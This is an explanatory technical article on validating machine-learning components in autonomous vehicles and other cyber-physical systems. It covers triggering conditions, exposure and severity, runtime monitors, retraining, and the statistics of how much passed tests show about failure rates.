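| Component error | The detector misses her for longer than the car can absorb (0.45 s at 15 m/s and 30 m) |
| Unsafe control action | The planner orders the brakes too late or not at all |
| Hazard | The car is closer to her than its stopping distance |
| Loss | Death or injury of a pedestrian |
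| Evidence | 52 failures in 100 fresh random runs |

A triggering condition is a condition of use that exposes a weakness in the system and so leads to a hazard. The term comes from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise in a road vehicle even though nothing in it has broken. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that engineers who follow the standard sort driving scenarios into four groups, by whether the scenario is known and whether it is hazardous. They then have to reduce the risk in both hazardous groups. By confirming the dusk region, the analyst has moved it from the unknown hazards to the known ones, and an effective measure would make it a known, non-hazardous scenario.

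### What the standards expect

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, summarise the clauses of ISO 21448 that concern such evidence. The dusk region can contribute to each of them:

| Clause | What engineers have to do | What the analyst can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Identify triggering conditions | The limits of the region |
| 8 | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Exposure, severity and a measure |
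| 9 | Plan how to verify and validate the system | The parameters, their ranges and the number of runs |
| 10 | Verify the system in known scenarios | New runs inside the region after the measure |
| 11 | Validate the system in unknown scenarios | Random runs outside the region |

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Hodge and colleagues, the standard requires engineers to generate rare scenarios artificially, both to find gaps in the training data and to check how well the network handles new inputs, but engineers may choose the method. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

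In a safety case, a reader must be able to trace each claim to the test runs that support it. Hodge and colleagues show how this could work for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles without hitting obstacles. A language model generates the layouts, and the simulator runs each one 50 times. The layout file and its results then become evidence for the claim that the robot avoids collisions.

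They count a layout as a triggering condition if it makes the robot violate a safety constraint at any moment, which corresponds to a negative robustness value. They then compare the language model's descriptions of the bad layouts to find what they have in common. The worst layout led to 89 collisions in 50 attempts. Its description mentions a "dense cluster of obstacles near the agent's starting point", but also a clear way out from the start. Such a description is a good lead, but it doesn't tell an engineer how many obstacles make a layout unsafe, or how close they have to be. A region with numerical limits, confirmed on fresh runs, is much stronger evidence.

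### Naming the condition in real photographs

The analyst could read the dusk condition off her simulator settings. When a network misreads real photographs, usually nobody has recorded the light or the angles, so engineers have to sort the images by eye. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) automate this work in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* with SEDE, a method that describes misread photographs in terms of simulator parameters. They tried it on networks that watch the driver's face so that a car can notice when the driver is falling asleep.

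SEDE first sorts the misread photographs into clusters. For each photograph, a program works backwards through the network and calculates how much every neuron contributed to the wrong output, which gives a table of numbers called a heatmap. Photographs with similar heatmaps probably went wrong for the same reason, for example because the face was turned far to the left, so the program clusters them together. It stops adding clusters when doing so would hardly make each cluster more uniform.

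SEDE then runs three evolutionary searches on the simulator for each cluster:

1. It looks for varied simulated images that belong to the cluster.
2. For each of these, it looks for a similar image that also belongs to the cluster and that the network gets wrong.
3. For each wrong image, it looks for a very similar one that the network gets right.

The program decides whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster by measuring how far its heatmap is from that of the most central photograph, then dividing this by the distance of the outermost photograph. If the outermost photograph is at 0.12, an image at 0.09 has a ratio of 0.75 and belongs to the cluster, while an image at 0.15 has a ratio of 1.25 and does not. The search lowers this ratio until all the images are inside the cluster, then makes them less alike. Without this second step, all the images might show people with blue eyes, and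 the rules would then include eye colour.

A rule-learning program compares the images the network gets wrong with those it gets right. In an example from Fahmy and colleagues, the network errs if the head is turned by more than 50.34° and is correct if the angle is below 13.34°. In between, it errs if the head is turned by more than 30° and also tilted by more than 60°. Because the two sets of images are so similar, the program leaves out whatever they share, such as everyone looking up. SEDE therefore adds the range of each missing parameter among the images the network gets wrong.

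Fahmy and colleagues tested three networks. Two sort the position of the head into nine classes, and the other locates 27 points on the face and counts as correct if its average error is below four pixels. One simulator was simple, with 13 parameters, and the other was more detailed, with 23. For every rule, they generated 500 new simulated images:

| Network | Correct on real photographs | Correct on random simulated images | Correct inside the rules | Average inside the rules |
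|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head position, simple simulator | 51.7% | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% | 50.0% |
| Head position, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% | 49.2% |
| Points on the face, simple simulator | 80.1% | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% | 26.0% |

The largest drop was about 81 percentage points, from 87.0% to 6.2%, but the average drops were 37, 36 and 17 points. SEDE found rules for 26 of the 31 clusters, and for 25 of those rules the difference from random images was statistically significant. In one of the other five clusters, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

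These checks show that the rules pick out difficult simulated images. Fahmy and colleagues did not check the rules on new photographs, where they may be less reliable. In the table, both head-position networks get about 86% of simulated images right but only about half of the real ones, so some causes of their errors on real images may be missing from the simulator. The network that locates points on the face does much worse on simulated images than on real ones, so some of its errors on images that match the rules may come from the way the simulator draws faces. An analyst can easily test a rule by photographing a few volunteers with their heads turned by 40° and by 60°.

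SEDE's three searches also took a lot of computing time, about 80 hours per cluster with the simple simulator and 400 with the detailed one. SEDE is worth using mainly when the misread images are real, because a decision tree gives the conditions directly for simulated images with known settings.

### From a wrong output to an unsafe order

SEDE's rules describe the regions where the network makes errors. Whether a misread face can harm anyone depends on how the rest of the car uses the network's output, which Fahmy and colleagues did not test.

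Suppose the network processes ten images a second, and an alarm goes off if it recognises a drooping head in at least 15 of the last 20 images. On images covered by one of the rules, the network is right half of the time. If its errors were independent, it would recognise 15 or more out of 20 only 2% of the time, so the alarm would fail to go off for 98% of sleeping drivers. An alarm that needed only five of the 20 images would miss 0.6% of them with the same network. The same error region therefore creates a serious failure region only with the first alarm.

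The errors are not independent, because images taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. The network may get all 20 wrong, and then neither alarm works. The analyst therefore has to run the complete system on whole image sequences and record how often the alarm fails. If the car acts on the network's output, for example by braking for pedestrians, she needs closed-loop runs for the same purpose, or a boundary like MLCSHE's that shows which errors the car can tolerate.

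She also has to check that the component error caused the failure. Suppose that 45 of the 52 collisions at dusk disappear when she replays them with the pedestrian's true position. For those 45, the unsafe control action recorded in the log is correct. In the other seven, the command record shows that the planner ordered the brakes in time, but the car slid on the wet road. These seven collisions need a separate entry because a better detector would not have prevented them.

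### How often the condition occurs

Exposure is how often a triggering condition occurs in real use. The share of failures inside a region can't replace it, as two regions with invented figures show. Region A occurs in 1 of 10,000 trips, and the car fails in 90% of them. Region B occurs in 1 of 100 trips, and the car fails in 5%. A million trips then give:

| Region | Trips in the region | Share that fail | Failures |
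|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| B | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |

Region B contributes over five times as many failures as region A. With the 10% threshold used so far, the analyst would not have counted it as a failure region. The threshold should therefore be lower for common conditions than for rare ones. Searches make regions like B even easier to miss, because they concentrate on places like region A, where failures are dense.

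Exposure has to come from the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs in use. The dusk region made up 15% of the tested space only because of the ranges the analyst chose. She could use traffic surveys, weather records or the logs of existing cars to find out how much driving takes place at dusk. The conditions may also depend on each other. Suppose 10% of trips take place at dusk, and in 1% of all trips a pedestrian steps into the lane of a car going faster than 13 m/s. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.1% of trips. But if people mostly walk home at dusk and 3% of dusk trips involve such a pedestrian, the correct figure is 0.3%, and multiplying the two averages would miss two thirds of the risk.

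A rule is useful in the hazard analysis only if someone can estimate how often its conditions occur. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that engineers estimate how often a shadow falls across a driver's face while her head is turned, which is possible but would probably require recordings from real cars. Nobody has such figures for a rule with a dozen parameters, such as the lamp's position and the camera's exact height, so the analyst has to drop the conditions that make little difference.

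### How bad the failure is

Accounting for severity can change the order of the two regions again. If 60% of the failures in region A kill someone but only 2% of those in region B do, a million trips lead to 54 deaths in A and 10 in B.

In the braking example, severity depends on how long the detector misses the pedestrian. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the pedestrian is 30 m ahead and the brakes respond at once, a miss of 0.8 s leads to an impact at 3 m/s. A miss of 1 s raises the impact speed to 6.7 m/s, and a miss of 1.5 s raises it to 11.6 m/s. The analyst should therefore record the impact speed in every run, since all three cases look the same in a count of collisions.

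In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue that the limits of safe operation should account for both the onset and the severity of failures, separately for each driving situation. They studied Alpamayo R1, a large network that receives camera images and produces a planned path and a sentence explaining it. They altered each of 1,996 recorded clips in eight ways, using four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, and darker and brighter images, which gave 15,968 pairs of a clip and an alteration.

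The network counted as starting to go wrong when the average distance between its planned path and the recorded path grew by more than 15% compared with the unaltered clip. Over all clips, the network stayed within this limit up to noise level 50. In four of the six situations with at least 30 clips, it was still within the limit at 70, the highest level tested.

For severity, they looked at the 5,443 pairs in which the alteration changed the network's explanation. In these pairs the planned path moved by 21.8 m on average, by a measure that adds up the shifts along the path, compared with 4.1 m when the explanation stayed the same. A statistical model divided the changes into six bands, and they called the top two, with averages of 76 m and 124 m, high-severity. The first and third columns of figures below are theirs, and the other two follow from their counts:

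| Situation | Highest noise within the limit | Explanation changed | High-severity share of those | High-severity share of all altered clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 50 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 40% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Turning right | 70 | 28% | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| Stop signals | 70 | 25% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Intersections | 70 | 36% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

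At stop signals and intersections, the network tolerated more noise than in lane keeping, but its errors were more often large. According to Priyadershi and Frtunikj, this is because a traffic light remains visible through heavy noise, but if the network misreads it, the car drives on instead of stopping. In lane keeping, they write, noise hides the faint markings sooner, but the car only drifts a little.

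The severity part of this argument is better supported than the onset part. The 15% limit is relative, so it allows a larger increase in error where the network was already inaccurate. The increase allowed is 0.20 m for lane keeping and 0.37 m at stop signals, which may account for some of the difference in tolerance. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj drew new random samples from their clips, intersections reached level 70 in only 58% of the samples and stop signals in 56%. They also write that failures at intersections are rare, but the explanation changed there more often than in lane keeping.

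All of this work used recorded clips, without a closed loop, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj state that large path changes are only a proxy for real harm. Their results therefore describe error regions. An analyst could use them to decide where to begin closed-loop tests, starting with intersections and stop signals, but the results would be a weak basis for raising the permitted noise level at intersections from 50 to 70.

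### Narrowing the operating conditions

Once the analyst knows exposure and severity, she can compare measures for reducing the risk. According to Hodge and colleagues, ISO 21448 brings in the principle that engineers reduce a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The quickest measure is usually to narrow the operational design domain, for example by limiting the car to 13 m/s at dusk.

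In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) derive such a limit for a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest. A single network controls the whole flight, so the usual control diagram would show only one box. They therefore divide the flight into three phases (take-off and cruising, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and ask how the network's actions could be unsafe in each. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone might fail to swerve, swerve when nothing is there, or swerve too late or too weakly. They then disturb the flight systematically and look for the conditions that cause these actions.

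They report the results for avoiding obstacles. With a single tree in the way, the drone reached the other side as follows:

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. In most failures, the drone swerved with the wrong strength. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in wind up to 4.5 m/s and with obstacles like those in training.

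Their own requirements don't support this conclusion. The drone has to stay at least 0.25 m away from obstacles, and they list anything closer as a hazard. Yet it came closer than that even in the successful flights around one tree without wind. The table counts a flight as a success if the drone arrived, but a robustness value (the smallest distance minus 0.25 m) would have been negative for some of those flights. A 95% success rate also means that one flight in 20 failed inside the proposed limit. They tested no wind speed between 4.5 and 9 m/s, so we don't know where the steep drop begins.

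With exposure figures, the analyst could judge what each limit would achieve. Suppose that out of 1,000 encounters with a tree, 700 happen in wind of up to 2.25 m/s, 200 at 4.5 m/s and 100 at 9 m/s. Without a limit, the drone would fail about 55 times. A limit of 4.5 m/s would cancel 100 encounters and leave ten failures. A limit of 2.25 m/s would cancel another 200 and might leave none, although the small number of flights makes this uncertain.

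The car's limit needs the same scrutiny. In the first set of runs, the car also failed in three of 20 dusk scenarios below 13 m/s, so the analyst has to test slower driving at dusk before she can call it safe. A driverless car must also detect that dusk has begun and slow down in time, which requires a monitor.

### A monitor and a fallback

A runtime monitor, such as the one MLCSHE's boundary is intended for, hands control to a simpler controller when the situation becomes dangerous. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A neural network normally controls the motor, and the backup is a simple controller that engineers can analyse mathematically.

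The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still stabilize the pendulum. Nesti and colleagues describe the state x by four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pendulum and the speeds at which they change. They calculate an index xᵀPx, where P is a fixed table of weights, chosen so that the simple controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. The network keeps control until the index reaches 1, for example after somebody pushes the pendulum. The simple controller then takes over until the index falls below 0.1. Without this gap between the two values, the controllers might alternate rapidly and make the pendulum unstable.

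The greatest danger is a state that the monitor treats as recoverable although it isn't. Nesti and colleagues searched for such states along the edge of the permitted area, varying the parameters of their pendulum model by 5%, and found none. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee there are none. A single bad command could also carry the pendulum from a permitted state to an unrecoverable one before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

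Sensors measure the pendulum's angles directly, but the car has no direct measurement of a pedestrian its detector has missed. The monitor therefore needs another source, such as radar, or it has to react to the triggering condition itself. A light sensor and the speedometer are enough to recognise "dusk, above 13 m/s", and the car can then fall back to a lower speed.

Such a fallback creates new hazards, which need their own entries in the log. Take region B, which accounts for 10,000 of a million trips and 500 failures. Suppose the monitor recognises 90% of the trips in the region and the fallback always works there. The remaining 1,000 trips then lead to 50 failures. Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 990,000 trips, so the car brakes hard 9,900 times unnecessarily. If one in 500 of these stops ends with a lorry hitting the car from behind, that adds about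 20 collisions. The total of 70 is far below 500, but a monitor with false alarms in 30% of trips would cause about 590 rear-end collisions, more than the 450 failures it prevents.

### Retraining the network

Retraining can remove the weakness itself, so the car can keep driving at dusk. Fahmy and colleagues used SEDE's rules to generate 50 new images per cluster. They retrained each network on these together with all the real photographs and 5% of the simulated images from its earlier training. For comparison, they did the same with random simulated images, and with random images selected for their similarity to the clusters. The average share of correct outputs on real photographs was:

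| Network | Before | Random images | Images similar to the clusters | Images from SEDE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the face | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head position, simple simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head position, detailed simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

SEDE's images led to the best result each time, with a gain of over 18 percentage points for one network. The gains are probably somewhat too high, because Fahmy and colleagues measured them on the same photographs whose errors had produced the rules, and kept the best of every three retrained networks according to its score on those photographs. For head position, all the test photographs show one person. The other two methods had the same advantages, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gains. Even the best head-position network still gets three photographs in ten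 wrong.

The table also shows that retraining with the other images lowered the accuracy of two of the three networks, in one case by more than seven points. A developer who assumes that adding plausible images can only improve a network may release a worse one. Senczyszyn and colleagues retrained their drone in increasing wind, with 3 million further time steps at each level, and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They don't report the results, so readers can't tell whether this removed the weakness.

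### What has to be tested again

Each measure makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete:

| Measure | What remains valid | What the analyst has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operational design domain | Runs in the conditions that remain, if the software there is unchanged | Exposure figures, and runs in which the car reaches the limit and has to react |
| Monitor with fallback | Offline results for the network, and runs in which the monitor would not have stepped in | All other runs, including those with false alarms, and the hazard analysis of the fallback |
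| Retraining | The requirements, the scenarios and the errors that the car can absorb | Error regions, failure regions, failure rates, surrogate models and any proof about the old weights |

The analyst can avoid rerunning some simulations by feeding the monitor the recorded data from old runs. If the monitor would never have switched during a run, the old result still holds, provided that the monitor doesn't slow the other software down. Nesti and colleagues measured delays for this reason. In their pendulum, the network's output took up to 3.98 ms to arrive, and the controller needed it every 4 ms.

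Retraining requires the most work, because every weight may have changed. The developers will naturally want to test the old failure region first, on fresh scenarios. But the rest of the space matters just as much. Suppose that after retraining, the share of failures at dusk above 13 m/s falls from 52% to 8%, while everywhere else it rises from 3.5% to 9%:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
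|---|---|---|
| Failures in the region | 52% | 8% |
| Failures elsewhere | 3.5% | 9% |
| Total, if the region makes up 15% of scenarios, as in the tests | 10.8% | 8.9% |
| Total, if it makes up 1% of scenarios, as in real use | 4.0% | 9.0% |

The new network looks better in the test results but would fail more than twice as often on the road. The analyst should therefore weight the new results by exposure before she closes the entry. If failures elsewhere have increased, she has to look for new failure regions among them.

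## What passed tests say about the failure rate

Suppose the developers retrain the detector once more, and the car passes all 500 new random runs. It may still be unsafe, because a car that fails an average of one run in 1,000 has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of passing 500 in a row. The analyst therefore can't report a failure rate of zero, but she can calculate how high the rate could be before 500 straight passes would be unlikely.

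### The limit that a clean record allows

Let p be the probability that the car fails in one run. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a car passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 passes, the limit is 0.6%. A car with a higher failure rate would pass all 500 tests less than once in 20 attempts. The probability that the rate is below 0.6% also depends on what the analyst knew before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

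The limit applies to real use only if she draws the runs from the operational profile, so that each condition comes up as often as it does on the road. At five minutes per run, one computer needs this long:

| Passes without a failure | 95% upper limit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 2 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 42 hours |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 104 days |
| 2,995,731 | 1 in a million | 28 years |

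A hundred computers would cut the last figure to 104 days. The limit also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the same 500 passes give a limit of 0.14% instead of 0.6%.

If one of n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.74/n, so showing a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,740 runs. The analyst must choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose she plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 4,740. A car with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no failures in 2,995 runs or one in 4,740, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

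She also has to convert the rate per run into a rate per hour or per mile. Suppose each run represents one encounter with a pedestrian in the lane, and a car has one such encounter in 500 hours of driving. A limit of one collision in 1,000 encounters then corresponds to one collision in 500,000 hours. Testing only the encounters saves her from simulating the uneventful hours between them, but she needs traffic data to support the 500-hour figure. These runs also don't measure how often the car brakes needlessly, which can happen at any time.

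### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Requirements for the most critical systems are far stricter than anything in the table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They don't consider this excessive, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

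Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single test unit would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 units running at once would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

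Faster testing helps only some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in 0.1 s, the same requirement takes 1.3 years of testing. Testing at that speed saves no time for a flight control system, which receives at least ten inputs a second, or for a car's camera that takes ten images a second.

Engineers have also tried to predict reliability from the rate at which repairs improve it. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Returns diminish because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a command and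 control system, where a 3.6-fold increase in the mean time to failure took almost 12 times as much testing.

Failure-rate predictions that account for repairs usually assume that each repair removes one fault and changes nothing else. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so this assumption fails. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures restores confidence. The analyst therefore has to restart the count of passed tests after each retraining.

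Cars have to meet less extreme targets, but deaths are still too rare for a test fleet to measure their rate. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to put an upper limit on their rates.

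ISO 21448, the standard behind the hazard log's triggering conditions, uses the same arithmetic. In Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues' *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), residual risk means the risk that remains after all safety measures. They follow the standard's example of an emergency brake, which must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If traffic statistics show one such collision in 2 million km, the makers must drive about 6 million km without needless braking, or about 12 million km with a safety factor of two. This target is cautious because most needless braking does not cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways to shorten such tests and found shortcomings in all of them. They found no method that could fully replace driving on real roads.

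### Evidence from before the test

A developer might object that nobody starts from complete ignorance. The makers have tested earlier versions, and the engineers know their work. Littlewood and Strigini include such knowledge with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program runs for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

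t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 1% chance of surviving the next 100,000.

Prior evidence can be counted as b extra hours of observation. The probability is then (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t), and the program has an even chance of running for another b + t₀ hours. If the makers want b + t₀ to be a million hours but can test for only 1,000, they need b = 999,000, so practically all their confidence has to come from the prior evidence.

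Past successes rarely justify strong confidence in the next product. If a company's last n products all met their target, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one does at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior knowledge of the success rate. After ten successes this is 11/12, so the next product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. They add that even this estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. An analyst who wants to count an old network's test hours towards a retrained one has the same difficulty.

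Multiplying the failure rates of two systems gives the rate at which both fail together only if they fail independently. If a camera detector and a radar detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can show that separately built programs fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini give a reason why they usually don't. Some inputs are harder than others for any program. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each detector independently misses 10% of pedestrians, and neither misses anyone in other weather. Each then misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of encounters, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

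### How much the numbers are worth

Some engineers responded to these results by giving up on failure rates and certifying software by the methods used to build it. Ashmore (2014) disagrees in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss ways to reduce the risk.

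In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject that use of their argument too. They deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do, and faster computers have raised it. But when simulation makes many tests practical, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment works correctly and whether the program that judges each run can be trusted. In an earlier study of emergency braking, for example, a faulty sensor output caused some collisions to count as passes.

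The analyst can include such doubts in the calculation. Suppose millions of passes support a failure rate of 1 in a million, but she sees a 1% chance that the simulator or the judging program is seriously wrong and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Her expected failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 11 in a million. More runs in the same simulator can't bring this below 10 in a million. Strigini's *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) suggests that the doubt is justified, since expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities so often turn out to be wrong.

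### Sampling where failures are common

Random runs are inefficient because most are in conditions that the car handles well. With importance sampling, the analyst runs more tests where she expects failures, then corrects for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the scenario's probability in the operational profile divided by its probability in her sample. She adds up the weights and divides by the number of runs to estimate the failure rate.

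Suppose a known failure region accounts for one in 1,000 encounters, an exposure of 0.001. A tester places 500 of her 1,000 runs inside it and 500 outside. Each run inside has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each run outside has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 100 runs fail, all inside the region, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10%.

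The 500 runs inside the region estimate its contribution to within about 18%. With ordinary random sampling, she would need about 480,000 runs to measure a rate of 0.0002 to within 20%, which would take more than four years of simulation at five minutes per run. But the weighted estimate is very sensitive to failures outside the region. A single one would have added 1.998/1,000, or about 0.002, and made the result eleven times as large.

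*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss et al., 2023) combines importance sampling with a surrogate model. Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, so that an aircraft landing autonomously can work out its position. They counted a missed runway as an error. This is a component error, because the study did not track how the landing ended.

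Their tests covered glide slopes (the angle of descent) from 1° to 7° and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. For real use, they assumed that the slope follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°, and that the network is needed more often the closer the aircraft is to the runway. The assumption about the slope has a large effect on the estimated failure rate. A network that missed the runway on every approach steeper than 5° and on no others would fail a third of the time in tests spread evenly over the range. Under the assumed distribution, it would fail on only about 3 in 100,000 approaches, because 5° is four standard deviations above the mean.

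If the true standard deviation were 0.7° instead of 0.5°, about 2 in 1,000 approaches would be steeper than 5°, almost 70 times as many, even though the network and the tests would be the same. Moss and colleagues recommend learning these distributions from historical flight data. The analyst can also recalculate the result with several plausible distributions, without running new simulations, and report the range.

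The surrogate may still miss a small error region between the simulated points, but the analyst can check its estimate with a modest number of ordinary random runs. If the estimated error probability is 0.0002, 3,000 random runs should contain 0.6 errors on average. If that estimate were correct, five or more errors would occur in only about one of 2,500 such checks, so an analyst who sees that many should distrust the surrogate.

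### The unexplored remainder

The failure region in the sampling example has a failure rate of 20%, and a hazard log would rightly list it. But it may be a small part of the total risk:

| Part of the operational profile | Exposure | Runs | Failures | Contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure region | 0.001 | 500 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| Everything else | 0.999 | 500 | 0 | Anything up to 0.006 |

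The 500 passes in the rest of the profile are consistent with a contribution to the failure rate anywhere from zero to thirty times that of the known region. If the makers fixed that region completely, the highest plausible failure rate would fall only from about 0.0062 to 0.006.

This affects where the analyst should use her next 500 runs. Inside the known region, they would narrow the uncertainty around its contribution of 0.0002 by a few hundred-thousandths. Outside it, if they all passed, they would halve the limit from 0.006 to 0.003. Lowering that limit to 0.0002 would take about 15,000 passes, or 52 days on one computer. A project can easily devote most of its effort to failures it has already found, because those runs produce visible results.

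### What a search can't tell

In the SimFusion study, about 40% of the scenarios in the slow-simulator searches ended in failure. A better search program would have found more failures in the same car, so this percentage doesn't measure how often the driving system fails on the road.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between three tasks, which are falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The program it describes does the first two. It learns to steer several other ships so that they collide with the ship under test, and its reward discourages abrupt changes of course. A collision found this way shows engineers a plausible weakness, but the number of collisions also depends on how well the program has learned to cause them.

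Importance sampling can't correct for this in most searches. The analyst would have to know how likely the search was to pick each scenario, and that probability would have to be above zero wherever failures occur. In an evolutionary search, the probability depends on which parents happened to survive, and large parts of the space may have had practically no chance of being picked.

A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Suppose the car fails in a small region that makes up 1% of the operational profile and can't be detected from the robustness values around it. A search program starts with 20 random scenarios, then spends its other 480 runs near a point elsewhere where robustness is low but the car doesn't fail. Only the first 20 scenarios can hit the failure region, so the search misses it 82% of the time, whereas 500 random runs would miss it 0.7% of the time. In this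 case, the search provides only as much evidence about the region as 20 random runs.

Sitorus and colleagues, following an earlier survey, write that engineers consider a system safe if a finite exploration finds no failure or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. The first criterion is much weaker than the second. The analyst can at least check whether the search would have found a certain kind of failure by running it on an older version of the car with a known failure region. If the search finds that region in only three of ten attempts, finding no failure in the new version means little. If it finds the region every time, she can be more confident that the new version has no similar weaknesses, but not that it has no different ones.

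### Four assumptions behind the limit

The upper limit of 1 in 1,000 after 2,995 passes is correct only if several assumptions hold. The numbers below show how much a single breach can change it:

| Assumption | Example of a breach | Limit after 2,995 passes | How the breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runs follow the operational profile | Night driving is 40% of real use but 10% of the runs | 0.4% | The conditions in the run log differ from those in traffic data |
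| The runs are independent | 300 scenarios, each with about ten near-copies | 1% | Many runs have almost the same parameters and robustness values |
| The simulator reveals real failures | It reveals only 11% of them, the share that one fast simulator reproduced in the SimFusion study | 0.9% | Passed scenarios fail in a second simulator or on a track |
| The network stays the same | Developers retrain it after 2,000 runs | 0.3%, from the last 995 runs | The log contains more than one software version |

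The first assumption is the hardest to check, because a condition that nobody thought of is missing from both the runs and the list of things to compare. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a standard test in which a car approaches another from behind. The test varies the speeds of the two cars but leaves out roadworks, which make failures much more likely. In July 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled software because its cars might drive into motorway construction zones at speed, according to a filing with the American road safety regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A test without roadworks can't reveal such a fault, however often it is run.

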